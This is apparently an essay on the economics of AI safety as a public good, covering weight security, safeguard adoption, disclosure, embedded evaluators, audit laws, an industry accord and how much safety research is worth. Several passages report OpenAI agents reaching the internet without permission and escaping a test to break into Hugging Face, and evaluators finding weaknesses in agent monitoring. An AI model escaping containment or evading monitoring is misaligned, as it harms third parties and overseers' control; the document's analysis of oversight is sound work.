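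Common standards are easier to sustain than agreements that need enforcement. Once most ports accept only one kind of tanker, a shipowner gains nothing by building another kind. According to *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of slides on a later paper by Barrett, states generally struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

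### How safety efforts combine

The table applies these types to five safety goods. An alignment method is a way of making a model pursue the goals its developer intends. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model.

| Safety good | How efforts combine | Whose effort decides |
|---|---|---|
| A new alignment method | Best shot | The team most likely to find it |
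| Minimum safeguards at every developer | Weakest link | The least careful developer |
| Security of model weights | Roughly weakest link | The developer that is easiest to rob |
| Restraint in deployment | Mutual restraint | Whoever is most tempted to release early |
| Shared test standards | Common standard | Enough developers to make the rest follow |

Research is not a pure best-shot good, because nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed. If three teams have independent chances of 20, 50 and 90 per cent of finding a method, the chance that at least one finds it is 96 per cent, six percentage points higher than with the strongest team alone. That gain may well be worth the cost of the two weaker teams, but it would be much smaller if all three were trying the same idea.

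The weakest-link rule also holds only approximately when theft is a matter of chance. Suppose three developers hold equally capable models and have independent chances of 99, 95 and 80 per cent of keeping the weights safe for a year. The chance that nobody steals any of them is 75 per cent. Raising the weakest developer's chance to 90 per cent increases that to 85 per cent, whereas perfect security at the strongest developer increases it only to 76 per cent.

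If the models are not equally capable, security matters most wherever the most dangerous one is kept. That security protects the public only for a limited time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. After that, a criminal may be able to download a similar model instead of stealing one.

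Test standards combine several types of public good. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies define dangerous levels of capability so differently that outsiders struggle to compare them or verify whether a model has crossed one. Agreeing on definitions is a coordination problem, like agreeing on the length of a metre, and a developer gains little by using its own. But if models must meet a common minimum before release, a developer whose model falls short gains by ignoring it. The paper warns of a race to the bottom without such a minimum.

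Only some of these goods appear in the two earlier attempts to classify AI safety, by AI Impacts in 2016 and by Blomquist and colleagues in 2025.

| Part of the problem | AI Impacts | Blomquist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical breakthroughs | Best shot | Best shot |
| Basic safety and monitoring everywhere | – | Weakest link |
| Standards for assessing safety | – | Total effort |
| Not keeping AI's benefits for one country | Mutual restraint | – |

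Blomquist and colleagues agree with AI Impacts about breakthroughs but disagree about what else has to go right. AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead development, and mainly feared that a successful government would keep the benefits for itself. Blomquist and colleagues fear unsafe development in any one place. Their worry fits the present better, because companies lead the field and new ones can enter it. But they discuss racing between states without including mutual restraint among their types of public good. This is a serious gap, because delaying a release is an act of restraint.

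Blomquist and colleagues also differ from Barrett by placing assessment standards under total effort. They mean the joint work of developing a standard, and they warn that AI developers may move to countries with lighter rules. That warning makes sense for a standard that sets a required minimum, but one that only provides a shared definition is unlikely to make developers move.

### From discovery to adoption

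The best team may decide whether a new safety method exists, but the method protects bystanders only if developers use it, so research and adoption are different goods. If one image generator refuses to make a sexual picture of a schoolteacher, the stranger who asked for it can try another. Her safety therefore depends on the least careful developer.

The *Singapore Consensus* says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In child safety, it describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. More research on detecting abusive images would therefore do less to protect children than getting every developer to use existing methods.

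How much partial adoption achieves depends on the kind of harm. For accidents, adoption works like total effort. Suppose three developers' agents each cause ten accidents a year and a new method prevents eight of every ten. If two developers adopt it, accidents fall from 30 to 14, which is two thirds of the reduction that full adoption would achieve.

Misuse is different because the attacker can choose the system. Suppose 300 people a year would each make a sexual picture of someone, 100 of them with each of three generators. Two of the companies then block these requests. If everyone they turn away moves to the third generator, there are still 300 victims. If half of them give up, there are 200. In either case, whoever runs the third generator now matters more than the two careful companies.

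Getting a developer to adopt a safety method may cost little compared with the research behind it. If a method costs a developer 2 million dollars to adopt and saves it only 1 million, the developer will not adopt it, even if society has already spent 15 million on the research. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 million would be enough to change that, as would further research that cut the cost of adoption by more than half. A more effective version would not help unless it also saved the developer more money or cost less to adopt.

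Careful developers have their own reasons to want a binding requirement. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that one company's carelessness could devastate the whole industry by destroying public trust, so a requirement might raise profits as well as welfare. But he expects companies to cut corners anyway, because most of the harm would fall on their competitors. Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest links is therefore harder to apply here, because his theory assumes that nobody gains from being the weakest, and a careless developer can gain time and customers.

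A requirement also has to apply to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. A weak minimum standard that applies only to the adapter can make the final product less safe. One plausible reason is that the builder then leaves safety work to the adapter, as A and B left theirs to C. Suitable standards for both companies make the product safer and improve its performance, compared with no regulation.

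Models that anyone can download pose a further difficulty because users can remove the developer's safeguards. The *Singapore Consensus* describes filtering training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. A developer must filter the data before training the model, so persuading it to do so after release is too late.

### Would anyone pay alone?

In Olson's "privileged" group, the member that gains enough to pay for the good alone must also be able to provide it. In AI safety, a party that gains enough is often unable to do so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who considered users, bystanders and nearly every sector of the economy vulnerable. For most risks, however, they assigned primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

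At least one state probably now stands to gain enough from AI safety research to fund it alone. The United States' annual output is about 30 trillion dollars. A research programme costing 1 billion dollars would pay for itself if it reduced Americans' expected losses by one thirty-thousandth of that output, even ignoring the benefit to other countries. China's economy is smaller, but its threshold would still be very low.

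The programme may still go unfunded, because a state that would pay alone would prefer somebody else to pay. Anomaly makes this point about best-shot goods in general. If two states would each gain 5 billion dollars from a programme that costs 1 billion, a state that pays is 4 billion better off. A state that waits gains 5 billion if the other pays and nothing otherwise, so it has reason to wait if it thinks the other is more than 80 per cent likely to pay. Both governments could overestimate that likelihood and wait, leaving the programme unfunded.

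A leading developer gains enough to fund research that its customers reward and some cheap precautions even if no one else contributes, but probably not enough to fund expensive work on catastrophes.

No state or developer can achieve universal adoption or mutual restraint alone. The United States can bind companies that operate there, but a developer elsewhere may refuse both its rules and its money. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a powerful state might set standards that serve its own interests and still benefit everyone. They add that such states may intensify the race if they act separately, which would undo some of the benefit.

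A group of states can do more. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that did not comply. Anomaly credits the sanctions with much of the treaty's success, but points out that industry also had cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals. States could similarly refuse to let developers sell AI systems that lack basic safeguards. This would put pressure on companies that need those markets, but much less on a developer that gives its model away, because people can download a copy without buying anything.

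## Transparency and outside oversight as shared goods

A government must identify careless developers before it can keep them out of its market. Developers know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and how well they contain those models. Publishing a test result makes it a public good, whereas an unpublished result is at most a club good.

Most people who benefit from a report of a software flaw never read it. A patient, for example, is safer because a hospital's technicians read the report and repaired their software. Similarly, knowledge about AI developers protects bystanders only through the people who act on it, and those people don't all need the same facts.

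| Mechanism | Who acts | What they need to know | When they need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Possible victims and those who defend them | What a new model can do, or what its agents have already done | Before the harm |
| Comparison | Buyers, insurers and regulators | How careful each developer is, measured in the same way | Before they buy, insure or approve |
| Assurance | Rival developers | How fast each developer is advancing | In time to respond |

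### Warning

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into a program that 500 hospitals use. Each hospital has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in this year, so the expected number of break-ins is ten. The developer publishes the weakness and 60 per cent of the hospitals repair it, which leaves 200 exposed. If attackers learn nothing from the publication, the expected number falls to four.

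But attackers can read too. If the chance of a break-in at the 200 exposed hospitals rises to 5 per cent, the expected number is ten again, and any further rise makes the warning harmful. In general, if a share *p* of the possible victims protect themselves and the warning multiplies the risk to the rest by *k*, expected harm falls only when

(1 − *p*)*k* < 1

A developer can keep *k* close to 1 by telling the hospitals privately and publishing the details after most of them have made the repair. This works when the developer knows who is at risk and those people can act on the warning. By contrast, the schoolteacher could do very little with the news that image generators had improved.

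Warnings about accidents are usually less specific. OpenAI saw its agents reach the internet without permission in late May 2026, about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. If it had announced this, some Hugging Face users might have removed the credentials they had left exposed. Many of them would probably have ignored the news, though, because nobody knew that Hugging Face would be the target.

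### Comparison

Suppose an insurer covers two developers against accidents that cost 100 million dollars each. The careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year and the careless one has a 3 per cent chance. Because the insurer cannot tell them apart, it charges each of them 2 million a year, and neither can lower its premium by taking more care. With a reliable report on the difference, the insurer could charge the careful developer 1 million and the careless one 3 million. The careless developer would then pay up to 2 million a year to become as careful as its rival, and bystanders would face fewer accidents.

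Insurers can use safety comparisons to set premiums, but premiums reflect only the losses they cover, so the comparisons do little about harm for which no developer is liable. Comparisons can also help people who want to misuse a system. Someone who wants a sexual picture of a teacher could use a ranking of image generators by refusal rate to choose the one most likely to comply. To reduce this risk, a regulator could see the full ranking while the public learns only which generators meet a minimum standard.

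A company can also publish a lot without revealing much. One test of a document is whether a careless developer could truthfully have published the same thing. For example, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say their mission is to benefit humanity, but Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that all three choose money when it conflicts with their mission. Whether or not she is right, an insurer could not use the mission statements to choose between the companies.

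Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more informative kind of report. Apollo, which tests models for signs of covertly working against their developers, wants evaluators to try to disprove a developer's specific safety claims. One claim it will examine at OpenAI is that the company's models have never attempted such subversion during internal use. A single recorded attempt would refute this claim, so a careless developer would risk being proved wrong by making it.

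### Assurance and the disclosure lag

A developer may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but it has to be able to see that they have. Fudenberg and Koh examine this problem by extending their two-firm model. Each firm now deploys its advances after a fixed lag, and its rival cannot see them until then. An advance also brings profits and danger only once it is deployed.

Suppose both firms have kept to the safety threshold so far. Each will keep to it while the other appears to, but will race from then on if it discovers that the other has sped up. A firm that breaks away can race unseen until its rival notices. Both then go at full speed, so the rival never closes the gap. If firms that keep to the threshold advance at 60 per cent of their top speed, a firm that cheats undetected for six months gets a permanent lead equal to 2.4 months of racing.

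Whether that lead is worth having depends on the risk. Restraint fails at low risk, however short the lag, and can hold at high risk, however long the lag. At intermediate levels of risk, it can hold only if the lag is short enough.

In the earlier example, profits grow by 10 per cent a year when firms race and by 6 per cent when they show restraint. If we also assume that a firm racing alone would see its profits grow by 14 per cent a year until its rival found out, and that both firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits.

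| Annual risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | None |
| 4.2% | 7 months |
| 4.5% | 17 months |
| 5% | 3 years |
| 6% | 7 years |
| 8% or more | Any |

With these inputs, using disclosure to cut the lag from nine months to three would make a difference only if the annual risk were between about 4.1 and 4.3 per cent. But the limits shrink as the industry speeds up. If growth, risk and the discount rate were all ten times as high, the three-year limit in the table would fall to less than four months. AI companies have been growing much faster than 10 per cent a year, so months of secrecy could matter a good deal to them.

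A short lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. In the extended model, both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, because neither gains by holding back if it expects the other to race. Even with a short lag, each firm needs a reason to expect the other to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside a company and follows its unreleased research, could shorten the lag. For that to work, the evaluator would have to tell rivals how far the company had got. A report on how well the company controls its models would be more useful to insurers.

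### Publishing every capability finding

Gan considers a much more radical kind of disclosure, in which every developer publishes all its capability findings at once. He calls this ideal open source. All developers then work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time, so none can improve its chance of winning the commercial prize by doing more research.

Full publication also changes how each developer weighs the danger. If one of three developers does extra research, everyone arrives sooner and the shared danger rises, each by a third as much as if all three had done it. The developer therefore weighs its gain from arriving early against the danger in the same proportion as a common rule would. With Gan's inputs, capability research falls to the same tiny share of computing power as under that rule.

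This is Arrow's argument about copying, except that here the result is welcome. Developers do less capability research when they cannot keep the rewards, and in Gan's model that makes the world safer. Publishing safety findings does not have this effect on the race, and neither does monitoring how much computing power goes to safety, which leaves capability findings private.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases would fall short of his ideal. A developer that publishes late has a head start until then. Any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can also read the findings, a possibility his model leaves out. A rival that read everything and published nothing would be better placed to race than any developer is today.

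Published capability findings would also reach people who build systems carelessly or want to use them for attacks. Gan's calculation covers only the danger from the three developers' own systems. Suppose publication enabled ten other groups to build comparable systems, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table adds this hypothetical risk to Gan's results for his high and low estimates of the danger.

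| | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race in secret | 75% | 25% |
| Full publication, danger from the three developers only | 6% | 4% |
| Full publication, with the ten other groups | 44% | 42% |

Publication would still be an improvement under the high estimate, but under the low one it would make a catastrophe much more likely. Anyone who recommends publication must believe both that racing is extremely dangerous and that few careless or hostile groups could use the findings. It would also be hard to reverse, because nobody can take back a published method.

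*Position* proposes a compromise in which a developer releases a small "analog" of its main model, with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights. The developer would release the analog one to three months after deploying the main model, and would first have to check that it did not make misuse easier. Outside researchers could study the kind of model the company builds without getting the main model's full abilities. Rivals would still learn little about the company's current speed, because the rule applies only to models it has already deployed.

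### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the facts support it, since the agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI.

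Wijk and colleagues published their outside investigation of the agents' behaviour about six weeks after the break-in. This was too late to help Hugging Face, but other companies could use the findings to prepare for similar behaviour. The evaluators could describe what had gone wrong but had no power to make OpenAI change anything.

Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit evaluators more regularly. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. According to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, the company gave the team laptops and office space and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares two of these arrangements with an earlier trial at OpenAI,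 using details from UA.News, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and records | One person from each, with an escort on site |
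| What the public gets | METR's assessments | Two reports | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Sensitive information |
| Can the evaluators discuss the removals? | Yes | Yes | Not on their own authority |

The bottom row matters because readers know to be cautious about a conclusion if evaluators can say that a company removed the evidence for it. Apollo has a similar right over what it hears from OpenAI's staff. It can publish such information only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

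The summer trial shows why outside checks are useful and how little the public may learn from them. The evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. An insurer reading the summary would therefore have to take OpenAI's word on the most important point, whether those weaknesses had been fixed.

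Other developers' evaluators can have much weaker rights than METR. Anthropic itself has three levels of evaluator, and those at the lowest level need its permission to publish. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Altman, promised in September. He also thinks that Goodfire's work, under one of the four agreements, looks much like ordinary contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

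Evaluators may go easy on the companies that choose or pay them. In most industries an auditor can afford to lose one client, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If an evaluator has four such clients of equal size, displeasing one puts a quarter of its income at risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. That would rule out the crudest conflicts of interest, but the company still decides which evaluators to let in.

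Employees who talk to evaluators can also come under pressure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, which makes a right of access to staff less useful.

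Embedded evaluators are better suited to warning and comparison than to assurance. Anthropic keeps information about its computing power and training from the public because it is commercially sensitive, but a rival would need that information to judge how fast Anthropic was advancing. CNA also reports that AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors.

METR might be able to get round this problem because it works with both companies. If the companies agreed on a limit, METR could confirm that each was keeping to it without revealing how. For now there is no limit to check, and the work METR and OpenAI have planned concerns misbehaviour and monitoring, not speed.

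### Audit laws

Laws can require disclosures that companies would rather not make. Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 315 (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law requires annual audits of safety practices by independent third parties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

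According to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, the law also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also protect employees who raise safety concerns.

Such a deadline would have helped little in July 2026 if it ran from the day a developer recognised an incident, because OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it. A report when the agents first reached the internet would have been more valuable. Whether a law leads to such early reports depends on how it defines an incident and on whether the developer's staff recognise one.

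California has concentrated on the auditors, with two laws its governor signed in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register with the state. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who in the previous 12 months was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for ten years. The governor later issued an order bringing some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

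These rules should make favouritism harder, but California does not require developers to have an audit. A developer might commission one because it can reduce the company's legal liability for harm. That gives the company an incentive to choose the most lenient auditor on the register, so the register will help only if the state removes auditors who are too lenient.

The European Union relies more on the regulator's own questions. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to provide documents and information, and it can fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. The risk of a fine gives developers a stronger reason to be truthful than they have when they report voluntarily. But the answers go to the Commission, so bystanders benefit only if officials act on them, and rivals learn about one another only if the Commission shares what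 it has learned.

### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. Tam reports that several bills in Congress would require independent audits or incident reports, but none had passed by late November. Instead, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

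Under the accord, each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members then reviews the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

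The companies have since accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor found, because the accord does not require anyone to publish the results.

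Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. It leaves every developer free to decide how much capability research to do, so each has as much to gain from speed as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more or better safety work, although a faster race would cancel part of the gain (between 26 and 34 per cent if safety research became more productive). Making the accord legally binding would not slow the race either, because it still would not limit developers' speed.

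In Gan's model, each developer chooses a speed once and cannot react to anything an auditor discovers, so the model is not a fair test of whether audits could affect the race by building trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, but only to what they see of each other, and the accord lets each company keep its audit results private. Under either model, then, the accord as written would not change the race.

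If the companies also let their auditors tell one another how far unreleased models had advanced, a firm that broke away would have less time before its rivals responded. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint might then hold without a legal speed limit, provided the risk was neither too low nor so high that the firms would hold back anyway. The companies would need to be careful about competition law, since Gan observes that even their regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. The arrangement would also give them no assurance about developers that had not signed.

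## What safety research is worth

Outside evaluators can find out how dangerous a developer's systems are, but a government also needs to know how much it is worth paying to make them less dangerous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, takes the way governments already value road safety and applies it to preventing a catastrophe that kills everyone. Charles Jones is a Stanford economist, now on leave to work at Anthropic. He wrote the estimate before he moved, according to Platypus Economics, a newsletter written by a friend of his.

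### From one life to a national budget

The method starts with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to reduce small risks of death, per expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a value of about 10 million dollars. Airbags cost Americans about 6 billion dollars a year and save about 5,000 lives, or 1.2 million dollars per life, so they are well worth the money.

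For a catastrophe, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Multiply the value of a statistical life, *V*, by the chance *δ* that the catastrophe kills a given person.
2. Multiply the result by *f*, the share of that risk that the spending would remove.
3. Multiply by the number of people at risk, *N*. This adds up everyone's benefit, as Samuelson's condition requires.
4. Divide by the number of years, *T*, over which people would pay.

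Worth per year = *N* × *V* × *δ* × *f* / *T*

In Jones's simple case, removing all of a 1 per cent risk is worth 100,000 dollars a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about 85,000 dollars). Spread over two decades, that is 5,000 dollars a year, or roughly 5 per cent of GDP. The table repeats the calculation for a sceptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller.

| | Jones's simple case | Sceptic |
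|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $10 million |
| Risk to each person | 1% | 0.01% |
| Worth of removing it, per person | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Worth to 340 million Americans | $34 trillion | $340 billion |
| Per year, over 20 years | $1.7 trillion | $17 billion |
| Per year, if spending removes a tenth of the risk | $170 billion | $1.7 billion |

The bottom row gives the most that such a programme would be worth paying for. It does not show that spending 1.7 billion dollars a year would remove a tenth of the risk.

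Jones supports his figure with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent, although he accepts that this may not have been the right amount. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves and governments could vaccinate their own citizens first, whereas a country that prevents human extinction protects every other country equally.

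Chevalier suggests asteroids as a closer comparison. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion on defence against them and lowered the chance that one wipes out its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Perhaps people mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier also suggests that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge and so puts little pressure on politicians. If she is right about that, low spending on asteroids is weak evidence of what safety is worth, though it suggests that governments may spend little on it.

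### How much risk the spending removes

The simple case leaves out how well the spending works. In Jones's full model, which he set out in a March 2025 draft, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. If society spends *k* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

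*δ*(*k*) = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^*k*]

Here *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that money could remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. The baseline values are 1 per cent, a half and a half, so spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. The person keeps spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety that dollar would buy. In the baseline, the period is ten years and future generations are given no weight.

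| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
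| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk instead of half, the best budget falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent of GDP, because it takes less money to remove most of that risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly runs in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These shares depend on the ranges he chose. For example, he drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2 per cent, so only one run in 20 had a risk below 0.1 per cent. His public conclusions are more modest. In slides from August 2025 he called it straightforward to justify spending 100 billion dollars, about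 a third of 1 per cent of GDP, and he told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is at least 1 per cent, or more than 310 billion dollars a year.

However, the model's percentages are hard to reconcile with the simple case. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs each person about 134,000 dollars. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at 10 million dollars a life is worth only about 33,000 dollars. The draft seems to mix its units. It measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period, so ten years of spending count as one. The August slides use the same inputs and report the same results.

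If both are measured in years, the first dollar buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety at the baseline values, and the best budget is zero. At a risk of 5 per cent, the first dollar buys about 2 dollars' worth, and some spending is justified again. It is worth checking how the published chapter deals with this before quoting "8 per cent of GDP", though the simple case does not depend on it.

Even by Jones's calculation, the best budget is zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent and the other inputs stay at their baseline values. The sceptic's programme assumes a risk of 0.01 per cent, so it is justified only if spending is far more effective than Jones assumes. The programme costs 34 billion dollars over 20 years, about a thousandth of a year's GDP. With Jones's baseline values, it would remove 1/2,500 of the risk, whereas the sceptic's table assumed it would remove a tenth. Neither figure is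 a measurement, and Jones's baseline describes an effort that would take up much of the economy. The first few billion dollars might achieve much more per dollar by paying for the most promising work.

Two people who agree on the risk can therefore still differ by a factor of 250 on how effective spending is. That gap is larger than the hundredfold difference between Jones's estimate of the risk and the sceptic's.

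### What the world spends now

The best recent figures cover foundations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November by the grant-making platform Manifund, warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that it may count some money twice. The table adds what little is known about governments and developers.

| Who pays | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
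| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million in 2025, $1 billion expected in 2026 | The 2025 figure counts public grants from two of its funds. Other grants are unknown. |
| Longview | Over $60 million in 2025, about $350 million in 2026 | The 2026 estimate doubles the growth in its published total over the first half of the year. |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million in 2026 | A plan mentioned in a job advertisement |
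| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million in 2026 | An announced plan |
| Governments | No comparable total | National institutes and research councils |
| Developers, jointly | Over $10 million since late 2023 | A shared fund that also includes philanthropic money |
| Developers, in-house | No comparable total | Staff and computing power |

The four foundations would together give about 1.5 billion dollars in 2026, if their plans hold and the double counting is small. The OpenAI Foundation would add to this, but the 1 billion dollars it plans to give that year covers all causes, and the share for safety is unclear.

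*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. Philanthropy has grown so fast since then that it may be ahead again. If governments were still ahead in 2025, they spent at least 460 million dollars that year, the sum of the two largest foundations' figures.

The developers' joint fund, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, is probably tiny compared with what the Forum's members spend on their own safety teams. But estimates of in-house spending depend heavily on what counts as safety work. Training such as RLHF could count as safety or as product development, and if a company spends 10 billion dollars a year on computing power, each percentage point it labels as safety adds 100 million to its total. In 2023 OpenAI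 promised to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superintelligent AI. That promise is hard to convert into dollars, and the team it was meant for has since closed.

If we add laboratories' funding to foundations' grants, we count some money twice. FAR.AI, an independent safety laboratory, announced commitments of more than 30 million dollars for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Part of that sum comes from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it is already included in those foundations' grants.

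If the risk is 1 per cent, cutting it by a tenth would be worth 170 billion dollars a year to Americans, far more than any plausible estimate of current spending. For the sceptic, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 1.7 billion, little more than the foundations alone expect to spend in 2026. A sceptic who counts only American lives could reasonably conclude that the world already spends enough. Someone who wants to persuade this sceptic to spend more would have to show that the next project is unusually effective, because the size of the risk alone would not justify the extra spending.

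### Computing power for safety

Developers can also shift computing power to safety research from serving customers or making models more capable. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which of those two uses should shrink. The paper came out in October, a month before Gan's race model, and starts from much the same takeoff and the same split of computing power, with 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers.

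A regulator may now move computing power into safety, but Gan limits customers' losses to 5 per cent of the services they would have received in the first 24 months, or about 0.4 per cent of five years' services. If the regulator must choose a constant safety share, it can raise that share to 14.8 per cent by taking computing power from customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If the regulator can vary the share over time, the chance falls to 51 per cent. The best plan puts more than a third of the computing power into safety at the start and returns the share to 5 per cent once capability is halfway to its final level. Starting early works better because the knowledge protects people during all the danger that follows, and because customers lose less while there is less computing power and the models are worse.

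Taking a unit of computing power from capability research instead of from customers would reduce the cumulative danger by 25 per cent more, because slower progress leaves more time to learn. But customers would lose 68 per cent more, because better models and the extra computing power they could use after the takeoff would both arrive later. It is therefore better to take computing power from customers while their losses are small. As they give up more, each further unit hurts them more, and it becomes worthwhile to slow research too.

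| Limit on customers' losses | Chance of catastrophe if only customers give up computing power | If research may give it up too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 51% |
| 15% | 36% | 34% |
| 30% | 30% | 21% |

The table assumes that customers can use all the computing power that becomes free after the takeoff. If they could use no more than their original 45 per cent, they would lose little from delay, and research should give up some computing power even under the 5 per cent limit. The answer also depends on Gan's assumption about how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. A different assumption could change whether research or customers should give up computing power in either case.

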